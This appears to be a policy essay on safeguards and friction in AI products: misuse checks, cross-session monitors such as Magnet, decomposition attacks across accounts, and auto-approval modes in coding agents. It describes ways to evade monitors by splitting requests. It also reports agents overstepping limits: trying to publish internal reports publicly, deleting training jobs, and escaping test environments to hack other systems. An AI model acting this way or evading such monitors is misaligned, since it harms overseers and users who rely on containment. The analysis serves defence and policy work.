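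An ID check probably deters casual misuse and makes it harder for banned users to return. It is weaker against a government or a criminal group with false documents. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes people who used an AI model to help them get remote jobs under fake identities. Such people have already prepared for employers' identity checks. There is little public evidence on how much misuse AI companies' checks prevent.

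Restricted access lets a company offer risky capabilities to only some users. OpenAI launched the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter cyber safeguards and reserves a more permissive version for approved security users, whom it still monitors. The access program began in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and OpenAI later added levels for people who could show they were cybersecurity defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Approval isn't automatic, and OpenAI also considers how applicants intend to use the model.

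In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get forbidden cyber help, the public version of Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and one answer is rarely enough for an attack, but refusals work better when something also limits repeated attempts.

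Stricter refusals also hinder defenders, because someone testing her own company's network asks many of the same questions as an attacker. To offset this, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion to subsidized access, training and other support for people who protect essential services. Customers can also hire approved security companies that use the restricted models on their behalf. The customers don't get direct access, and safeguards can include logging and limits on what the security companies may test.

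Someone making a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, whereas a cyberattack can take place entirely on computers. But a single successful biological attack could kill a very large number of people, which gives companies more reason to refuse borderline requests. Much of the burden of these refusals falls on biologists working on vaccines or disease surveillance, unless a company vets them and gives them wider access.

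Rate limits mainly affect people with one account. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run in the institute's test used 73.1 million tokens. If a company capped each account at five million tokens a day, that run would take about 15 days, but someone with 15 accounts could finish it in a day. A developer with a large project would face the same cap.

A delay prevents harm only if someone notices the attack in the meantime. In the espionage case, the model made thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second, and the sustained activity eventually led to the group's detection. A lower rate limit would have slowed the group, but it might also have made the group's activity look more ordinary. We therefore can't tell from this case whether stricter rate limits would have helped.

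Anthropic took ten days to work out the full extent of the operation and banned accounts as it found them. By then, some intrusions had succeeded, and a ban by one company can't prevent a group from using another company's model. Bans can also lock innocent users out of a tool they may need for work. OpenAI has a milder option. It trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts OpenAI considers high-risk, so a user flagged by mistake loses some answers but keeps the account.

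Staged release can give defenders time to fix weaknesses before attackers have the same tools. When Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave security researchers limited access, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. Mythos was the first model to complete one of the AI Security Institute's simulated attacks on a company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later became the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attack simulations. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the institute's view that the gains weren't limited to one family of models. One company's delay therefore protects people only until another company releases a similar model.

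Outside testers can also have little time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute tested the model from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI published its safety report on the model on 17 November.

### What open-weight models change

None of these measures can control an open-weight model after its release. People who download it need no account and can retrain it to remove its refusals. Restrictions on a company's own service therefore protect people only from misuse that the best downloadable models can't support. Once a downloadable model matches GPT-6.2 Astra, restricting Astra will achieve little. Until then, the restrictions give people time to repair weaknesses.

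Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) show in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* that the difference between open-weight and restricted models can matter. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b solved none of a set of hard security exercises alone, but about 37–40% when it could delegate parts of the work to the stronger GPT-5.2, which OpenAI does not offer for download. Refusing or detecting those requests could have removed most of the benefit. Both models are now old, so the difference may be larger or smaller for current models.

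### Detecting a harmful project across sessions

GPT-5.2 received only parts of each exercise in that experiment, so a monitor that judged every session separately had little evidence of misuse. An attacker can remember the whole plan even if the assistant retains nothing between sessions. The company can keep safety records of past sessions without giving the assistant persistent memory, so detecting misuse doesn't require exposing ordinary users to the memory risks described earlier.

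Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured how much splitting a project helps an attacker. They divided two harmful projects into steps and tested nine models, counting an attempt as successful if the results met at least half of a list of criteria. The success rate was 18.7% when one message contained every step, 26% when the steps came one by one in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each step had its own session. Fewer of the failures were refusals when the sessions were separate. Splitting the project made no meaningful difference for two of the models.

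They then tested three detectors on 336 scenarios that included attacks and ordinary conversations.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Judges each session separately | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| Reviews the 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | About 95% |

Magnet uses expert-written lists of the components that various harmful projects require. A model checks the assistant's output in each session for these components, and Magnet adds any that the model finds to the user's tally. If a project needs five components and the user has obtained a different one in each of four sessions, the tally is four out of five, no matter how many innocent chats came in between. Magnet flags the user once the tally reaches a set share of the list.

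Most of the improvement came from looking across sessions, since Magnet caught only three percentage points more attacks than the simpler cross-session detector. Magnet also can't detect a project that no expert has listed. Isak and Dressman assumed that each attacker used one account, but a determined attacker may use several.

Brown and colleagues built a monitor to detect harmful projects spread across accounts. It groups similar requests from different users, and when a group contains enough weak signs of misuse, a language model reviews them together. In simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 65.8% of attacks, while a monitor that judged conversations separately caught 55%. Both raised false alarms in 1.47% of harmless conversations, so in a service with a million harmless conversations a day, either would wrongly refuse a request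 in about 15,000 of them.

The cross-account monitor added little delay for about 99% of traffic. But its advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew, and a real service may have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Six people who fully understood how the monitor worked spent two months trying to defeat it. They often reused similar tricks across accounts, which helped the monitor catch them.

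A more careful attacker might leave no such traces. Suppose three accounts each ask a harmless question, and the three answers together would be dangerous. The requests might look identical whether the accounts belong to one person or three strangers. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove that no monitor can reliably stop the attack while blocking few harmless requests if the attacker can retry from accounts the service can't link. All ten policies they tested either failed to stop attacks or blocked too many harmless requests.

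Sun and colleagues conclude that a defence also needs something such as a reliable way to identify users or a cost for opening new accounts. This strengthens the case for ID checks. Even if they rarely stop an attacker directly, they can make rate limits, bans and cross-session monitoring work better by making extra accounts harder to get.

Linking sessions reduces everyone's privacy, because the company has to keep and compare records about people who have done nothing wrong. Magnet's tally never shrinks, so a security student who asks about many subjects over several years could look like an attacker. Old entries could expire, but a patient attacker could wait until they did. Linking accounts is more intrusive, since someone may use a separate account for health questions to keep them from being connected with their name.

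A company can better protect most users' privacy by reviewing sessions together only for users whose activity has already raised concern. OpenAI does something similar when it gives its monitoring systems more context about high-risk users. But a company that does this may miss a harmful project if each session looks harmless on its own.

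## How do companies decide which friction to remove?

AI companies tend to remove friction that users complain about or bypass, once they have a replacement for it. They keep more of it for payments, messages to other people, and business customers whose administrators want some control. In their documents, companies cite both safety and productivity as reasons, but rarely show which mattered more.

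### Auto mode, from preview to default

Claude Code originally asked for permission before every file write and shell command. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic's March 2026 announcement of a research preview, called this a safe default but acknowledged that users couldn't start a large task and walk away. Some developers skipped permission checks altogether. Anthropic presented auto mode as a middle path between approving every action and skipping the checks.

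| Date in 2026 | Where auto mode applied | Status |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Code on the Team plan, with Enterprise and API users to follow within days | Preview that users had to switch on |
| 14 August | New Claude Code sessions on individual and Team plans | Default |
| Late October | New sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans | Default |

Anthropic's safety argument changed during those months. In March it compared auto mode with skipping all permissions, and still recommended running auto mode in an isolated environment. In August it compared auto mode with manual approval, and claimed that auto mode did at least as well on every measure it had tested. By then it had results from the experiment with paid testers, the flagged sessions and the outside attacks.

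Anthropic also described three actions that the reviewer stopped inside the company. In one, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, an agent tried to shut down processes across a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. These examples show what the reviewer can prevent, but not how often it fails.

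The other reasons concerned output. Anthropic says that at business customers that have adopted auto mode, the people who use it ship about 25% more pull requests. These users chose auto mode, so they may already have been more productive or keener on agents. And if a colleague has to review 25 pull requests a week instead of 20, that extra work offsets some of the attention the developer saved on prompts.

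In *Running auto mode in production*, an Anthropic post about three customers, Vorwerck (2026) adds that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. A mode that removes most prompts will lengthen those gaps almost by definition. One of her examples, from an engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro, shows the practical benefit more clearly. He started an agent at 10 p.m., and it worked until 5 a.m. and left him three pull requests.

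Anthropic kept some barriers. It designed auto mode never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command herself, which takes more work than clicking "allow" did.

### Who got time to object

Anthropic announced the new Claude Code default on 7 August, a week before it took effect for individual and Team subscribers. Users who had set their own default kept it, though some others who had chosen a different mode could get a one-time prompt suggesting a switch. Enterprise customers and people who used Claude Code through cloud providers stayed on the old default to give administrators time to review the change. Anthropic planned to switch them within about a month, after notifying Enterprise administrators.

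In October it again promised to email Enterprise administrators before auto mode became their organizations' default. Large customers can therefore prepare for the change or refuse it in advance, while individual users have to notice a message and find the setting.

The October extension went beyond the published evidence. Anthropic said it had used its findings to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but that the data in its article were specific to Claude Code. Most of those data concern programmers' commands, whereas people use the other Claude apps for tasks such as correspondence and documents.

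The customer examples in Vorwerck's post suggest why this matters. The Nuro engineer uses auto mode for all his coding, but when Claude reviews a colleague's pull request for him, he checks each review before it goes out. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages because he doesn't want Claude to speak for him. An engineer at the software company Gusto verifies each action by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. All three trust the reviewer with routine work but want to make the decision themselves when a mistake would affect other people or running systems.

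### Memory in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

Forgetting between sessions began as a technical limit, and companies have removed it as memory became cheaper and more useful. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT's memory changed. From April 2024, ChatGPT saved notes mainly when a user gave a strong cue, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". In April 2025, it began drawing on past conversations through a background process OpenAI calls dreaming. A new version, which Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* dates to June 2026, also updates notes as time passes, for example by changing a note about a planned trip to say that the trip has happened.

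OpenAI said that outdated and incorrect notes were reasons for the redesign. The computing power it required also affected who got it and when. OpenAI considered it practical to offer free users a version of dreaming that met its standards only after cutting the computing power needed to serve them about fivefold.

OpenAI tested whether ChatGPT recalled facts about users, followed their preferences and accounted for the passage of time. According to Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory*, factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and adherence to preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. Accuracy over time rose from 52.2% to 75.1%, so the new system still failed about a quarter of the tests in which the date mattered.

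These tests measure whether memory helps when it should, but not whether a memory affects an unrelated answer or makes the model too agreeable. A company that measured only recall would have rated Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 highly, despite their other failures in the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues. OpenAI did test whether its safety summaries made replies safer, and it may have run unpublished safety tests on dreaming too.

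Users have some control over what ChatGPT remembers. They can read and correct a summary of what it has learned, or use temporary chats, which neither use nor create memories. But these controls may do less than a user expects. According to OpenAI, "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to something less often without deleting the source, and deleting the remembered information doesn't delete past chats. Thurrott adds that turning off the new system brings back the old saved memories. Someone who wants ChatGPT to start without any memories has to check several settings.

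Anthropic introduced automatic memory in Claude for business customers in September 2025 and for individual subscribers in October. Claude kept a separate memory for each project, and users could edit what it had stored or use incognito chats. Anthropic said it had tested whether memory could reinforce harmful patterns, make Claude too accommodating or help people get around safeguards, and had adjusted the feature after finding problems. Those were the right things to test, but Anthropic did not include failure rates in the announcement.

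In August 2025, Google gave Gemini memory of past chats and turned it on by default. Users could turn it off or use temporary chats. The announcement was mainly about personalization and privacy controls.

A company can also put friction back, as Microsoft did with Recall, a Windows feature announced in May 2024 that takes regular screenshots so that users can search their past activity. After security researchers showed how easily someone with access to a computer could read the stored data, Microsoft made the feature opt-in and required users to confirm their identity before opening it, then delayed the release. Because the flaw was specific and anyone could understand it, Microsoft had a harder time defending the design with less friction.

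### OpenAI's agents, from watch mode to dots

OpenAI started its consumer agents with close supervision. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) summarizes three levels of control described in the system card for Operator, a web-browsing agent OpenAI launched in January 2025. Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences. On sensitive sites such as email, it used "watch mode", which required the user to supervise actively. It refused some high-risk tasks.

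Its successor, ChatGPT agent, kept this arrangement. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches powerful ChatGPT agent that automates complex tasks* reports that sending email required watch mode and that OpenAI blocked risky actions such as bank transfers. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* also describes confirmations for high-impact actions and watch mode on certain sites.

Other limits were less clearly safeguards. When Ars Technica tested the agent mode in Atlas, OpenAI's browser, tasks tended to stop after a few minutes. Its article *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026) treats this as a defect that ChatGPT Work, the next product, was meant to fix. The Decoder reported monthly limits of 400 messages for Pro subscribers and 40 for Plus and Team. According to the software vendor Spur, ChatGPT Work replaced the agent mode and its task limits with a usage allowance that depends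 on the size of the job.

ChatGPT Work, launched in July 2026, can work for hours and run scheduled jobs while the user is away. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) says that users still approve important actions, while a model reviews important actions that involve connected tools. It doesn't mention watch mode, and watching every step makes little sense when the product is meant to work while the user does something else.

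In September, OpenAI introduced dots, agents that run continuously. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that each dot has its own cloud computer, can connect to more than 4,000 apps and asks for approval before sensitive actions. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) adds that users can set their own rules and that a separate check runs before a dot acts. In under two years, agents have gone from running unattended for minutes to running indefinitely, but a person still has to approve some sensitive actions.

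### Two companies, two defaults

OpenAI and Anthropic make nearly the same case against frequent approval prompts. In their account of OpenAI's Auto-review, Trębacz and colleagues argue that approvals drive users towards riskier settings, and they report many examples among OpenAI employees. One configuration file always allowed a command that started another copy of Codex with its protections off.

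Even so, OpenAI hasn't made automatic review the general default on the desktop. *权限* ("Permissions"), from the Chinese version of OpenAI's documentation, recommends starting with "Ask for approval" for most tasks. Desktop users who want automatic review have to enable it in the settings and then select it.

One likely reason for the difference is that Codex's sandbox already avoided many of the prompts that Claude Code's old default produced, so Anthropic had more prompts to remove. The two defaults may therefore differ less in how often they interrupt users than one would expect from their names.

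OpenAI follows a rule it states for its own staff: everyday low-risk actions should be "frictionless" and higher-risk ones should stop for review. The results vary by product. Codex's requests to use other apps on the computer go directly to the user, even if automatic review is on. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, actions that write or change data need a person's approval by default, but the agent's builder can alter that.

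The permissions for connected apps also depend on whose data is at risk. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists settings from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions", but the standard account-wide selector doesn't offer the most permissive one. A person with an eligible personal account may be able to click "Always allow" on a prompt, but a member of a company's managed workspace can't. The workspace restriction is sensible because an employee who is tired of prompts could otherwise give up a protection that mainly benefits her employer.

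Google and Microsoft have described alternatives to asking people to approve every action. According to Bengio and colleagues, Google Cloud recommends "agent undo stacks", which group an agent's actions so that a person can reverse them together. Microsoft points to an approval feature in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, as an example of asking more selectively.

### Who bears the cost of a prompt

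Approval prompts interrupt users every day, while serious mistakes are rare. If an agent makes one serious mistake in every 1,000 working days, a developer who works 220 days a year will see one about every four and a half years, but she could answer dozens of prompts in a morning. She will mostly complain to the company about the prompts.

Some of the damage from mistakes also falls on people other than the user. Suppose a set of confirmation prompts takes a user ten hours a year and prevents mistakes that would take 15 hours to repair, five of her own time and ten of her colleagues' or customers'. Removing the prompts would save her a net five hours, so a company that listens only to its users would remove them, even though the total time lost by everyone, including her, would rise by five hours.

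Competition also pushes companies to remove friction. OpenAI released Auto-review in April 2026, about a month after Anthropic previewed auto mode. Keverenge describes dots as OpenAI's answer to Muse, a rival from Meta. A customer may switch from an agent that stops every few minutes to one that can work overnight before learning which is safer.

However, companies can compete on safety. When Anthropic announced the new default, it published an outside test in which prompt injections succeeded against Codex but not against Claude Code. It also stopped charging subscribers for the extra text that the reviewer processes, so using the reviewer no longer cost them more than having no protection. Companies have a reason to make such improvements when customers can see and compare the results.

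The people who design these products also use them all day. Anthropic staff told Willison that almost everyone in the company uses auto mode, and Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review accounts for most of the text that Codex's desktop app processes inside OpenAI. The designers therefore know in detail how annoying friction can be and how the products fail. But they have security teams and colleagues who understand the reviewer, so they may underestimate the risk to customers who lack that support.

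### Who runs the tests

The companies usually choose the tests that justify removing friction, and often run them too. Anthropic hired the vendor for the experiment with human testers, commissioned the prompt injection test, and analysed the flagged sessions itself. OpenAI measured Auto-review on its own employees' sessions and on synthetic attacks. Outside testers make some of these results more credible, but academic researchers who wrote their own tasks found far more errors in both products' reviewers.

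The choice of comparison matters as much as who runs the test. Anthropic asked whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. That is the right question for someone choosing between the two settings, but it leaves out other designs Anthropic could have built, such as a few detailed prompts for irreversible actions. A reviewer could be much safer than the old prompts and still be less safe than a design that uses both a reviewer and prompts.

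A safety improvement can also lower a product's score on measures of convenience. OpenAI tested Auto-review on real, user-approved requests to leave the sandbox, and reports that it approved 99.1% of them. If some users had approved dangerous requests out of habit, a reviewer that refused those requests would have scored lower for usability. OpenAI tracks other signs of friction in production, including delays, refusals and the commands that the reviewer often flags, but mistakes that nobody noticed are much harder to count.

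These worries don't make the companies' reasons false. The strongest reply is that a safeguard protects nobody if people switch it off, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already started with prompts bypassed. Engineers at Nuro hated the prompts, but the company considered it too dangerous to turn them off. Before auto mode existed, the Nuro engineer had built his own substitute, in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person through Slack. A better default would help most of the people who would otherwise turn the prompts off.

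The reply supports replacing bad prompts but includes no guidance on what should replace them. The companies designed the prompts that users ignored, so the high approval rates are evidence against those prompts, not against human decisions in general. The Nuro engineer's own system still sent one action in ten to a person.

### Laws and outside pressure

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output, and to stop the system with a button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the law mentions by name. Given the research on that bias, a warning in the manual would probably not be enough.

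The article applies to the products discussed here only in limited cases. It covers high-risk systems, which include those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, along with AI in certain regulated products. An agent that edits code or tidies a mailbox usually wouldn't count as high-risk, but the same agent could if an employer used it to rank job candidates. Even then, Article 14 doesn't generally require approval of every action. Its most specific requirement is that at least two people must normally confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it.

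These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the Parliament and the Council have since backed fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. On that timetable, companies made all the product changes described here before the duties applied.

Companies have told the US government that frequent approvals don't work well. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the national standards institute NIST, asked for advice on securing agents. Bengio and colleagues report that both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity named approval fatigue as a central weakness. Anthropic sent its response on 9 March 2026, the same month it released auto mode. Its evidence on fatigue is good, but Anthropic had an interest in how the government judged frequent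 approvals because it was about to sell an alternative.

The Singapore Consensus, whose contributors include AI company researchers, academics and government institutes, accepts that people can't approve every action in long tasks. It recommends that developers relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". It also cites a Singaporean government framework that calls for human approval of actions that are high-stakes, irreversible, out of character or beyond limits the user has set.

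Auto mode only partly fits this recommendation. Anthropic tested the system before making it the default, so one could argue that auto mode as a whole had earned its autonomy. But a new customer gets it in the first session, before the agent has shown how it handles her files or her kind of work. The Consensus isn't binding, and it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough.

European regulators have stronger powers over the companies' most capable models. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The inquiries concern how the companies contain and test models, and some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. The inquiries are unlikely to settle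 how often an email agent should ask permission, but they could make it more expensive for companies to rely on test environments that agents can escape.

### What the companies tell their models

Both companies also publish principles for how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that Claude should generally put safety first when aims conflict. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. Anthropic's reason is that a model may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values without knowing it.

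The constitution also says that waiting for a person can take a lot of time on long tasks, and suggests that Claude look for ways to keep working, such as making its choices clear and reversible. But it says a pause for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay before a potentially destructive action. The evidence on prompts supports a similar rule. Auto mode follows this rule when the reviewer blocks a destructive command and the agent asks the user, but not when the reviewer wrongly decides that the user has already agreed.

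OpenAI's Model Spec, which OpenAI reorganized in October 2026, is founded on faithfulness to what people intend, within firm limits set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight. Human agency is another of its five main values. Under the Spec, people's instructions are ordinarily the clearest sign of what they value, and the model is expected to use judgement when those instructions don't cover a situation. An agent that works for hours without asking questions will have to use its judgement more often, because its user gives fewer instructions along the way.

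Both documents cover how the model should treat human oversight, but neither commits its company to a particular number of prompts. Product teams decide how much oversight a customer has to exercise. Claude can respect every decision its user makes even when the settings require very few. Removing prompts therefore doesn't contradict the published principles, but it makes them depend more on the model's judgement about when a person would want to be asked.

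Trębacz and colleagues hope that agents like Codex can one day have the same permissions as employees. But employees' permissions are limited too. A company may trust an accountant completely and still require a second signature on a large payment, because even careful people make mistakes and someone else may bear the loss.
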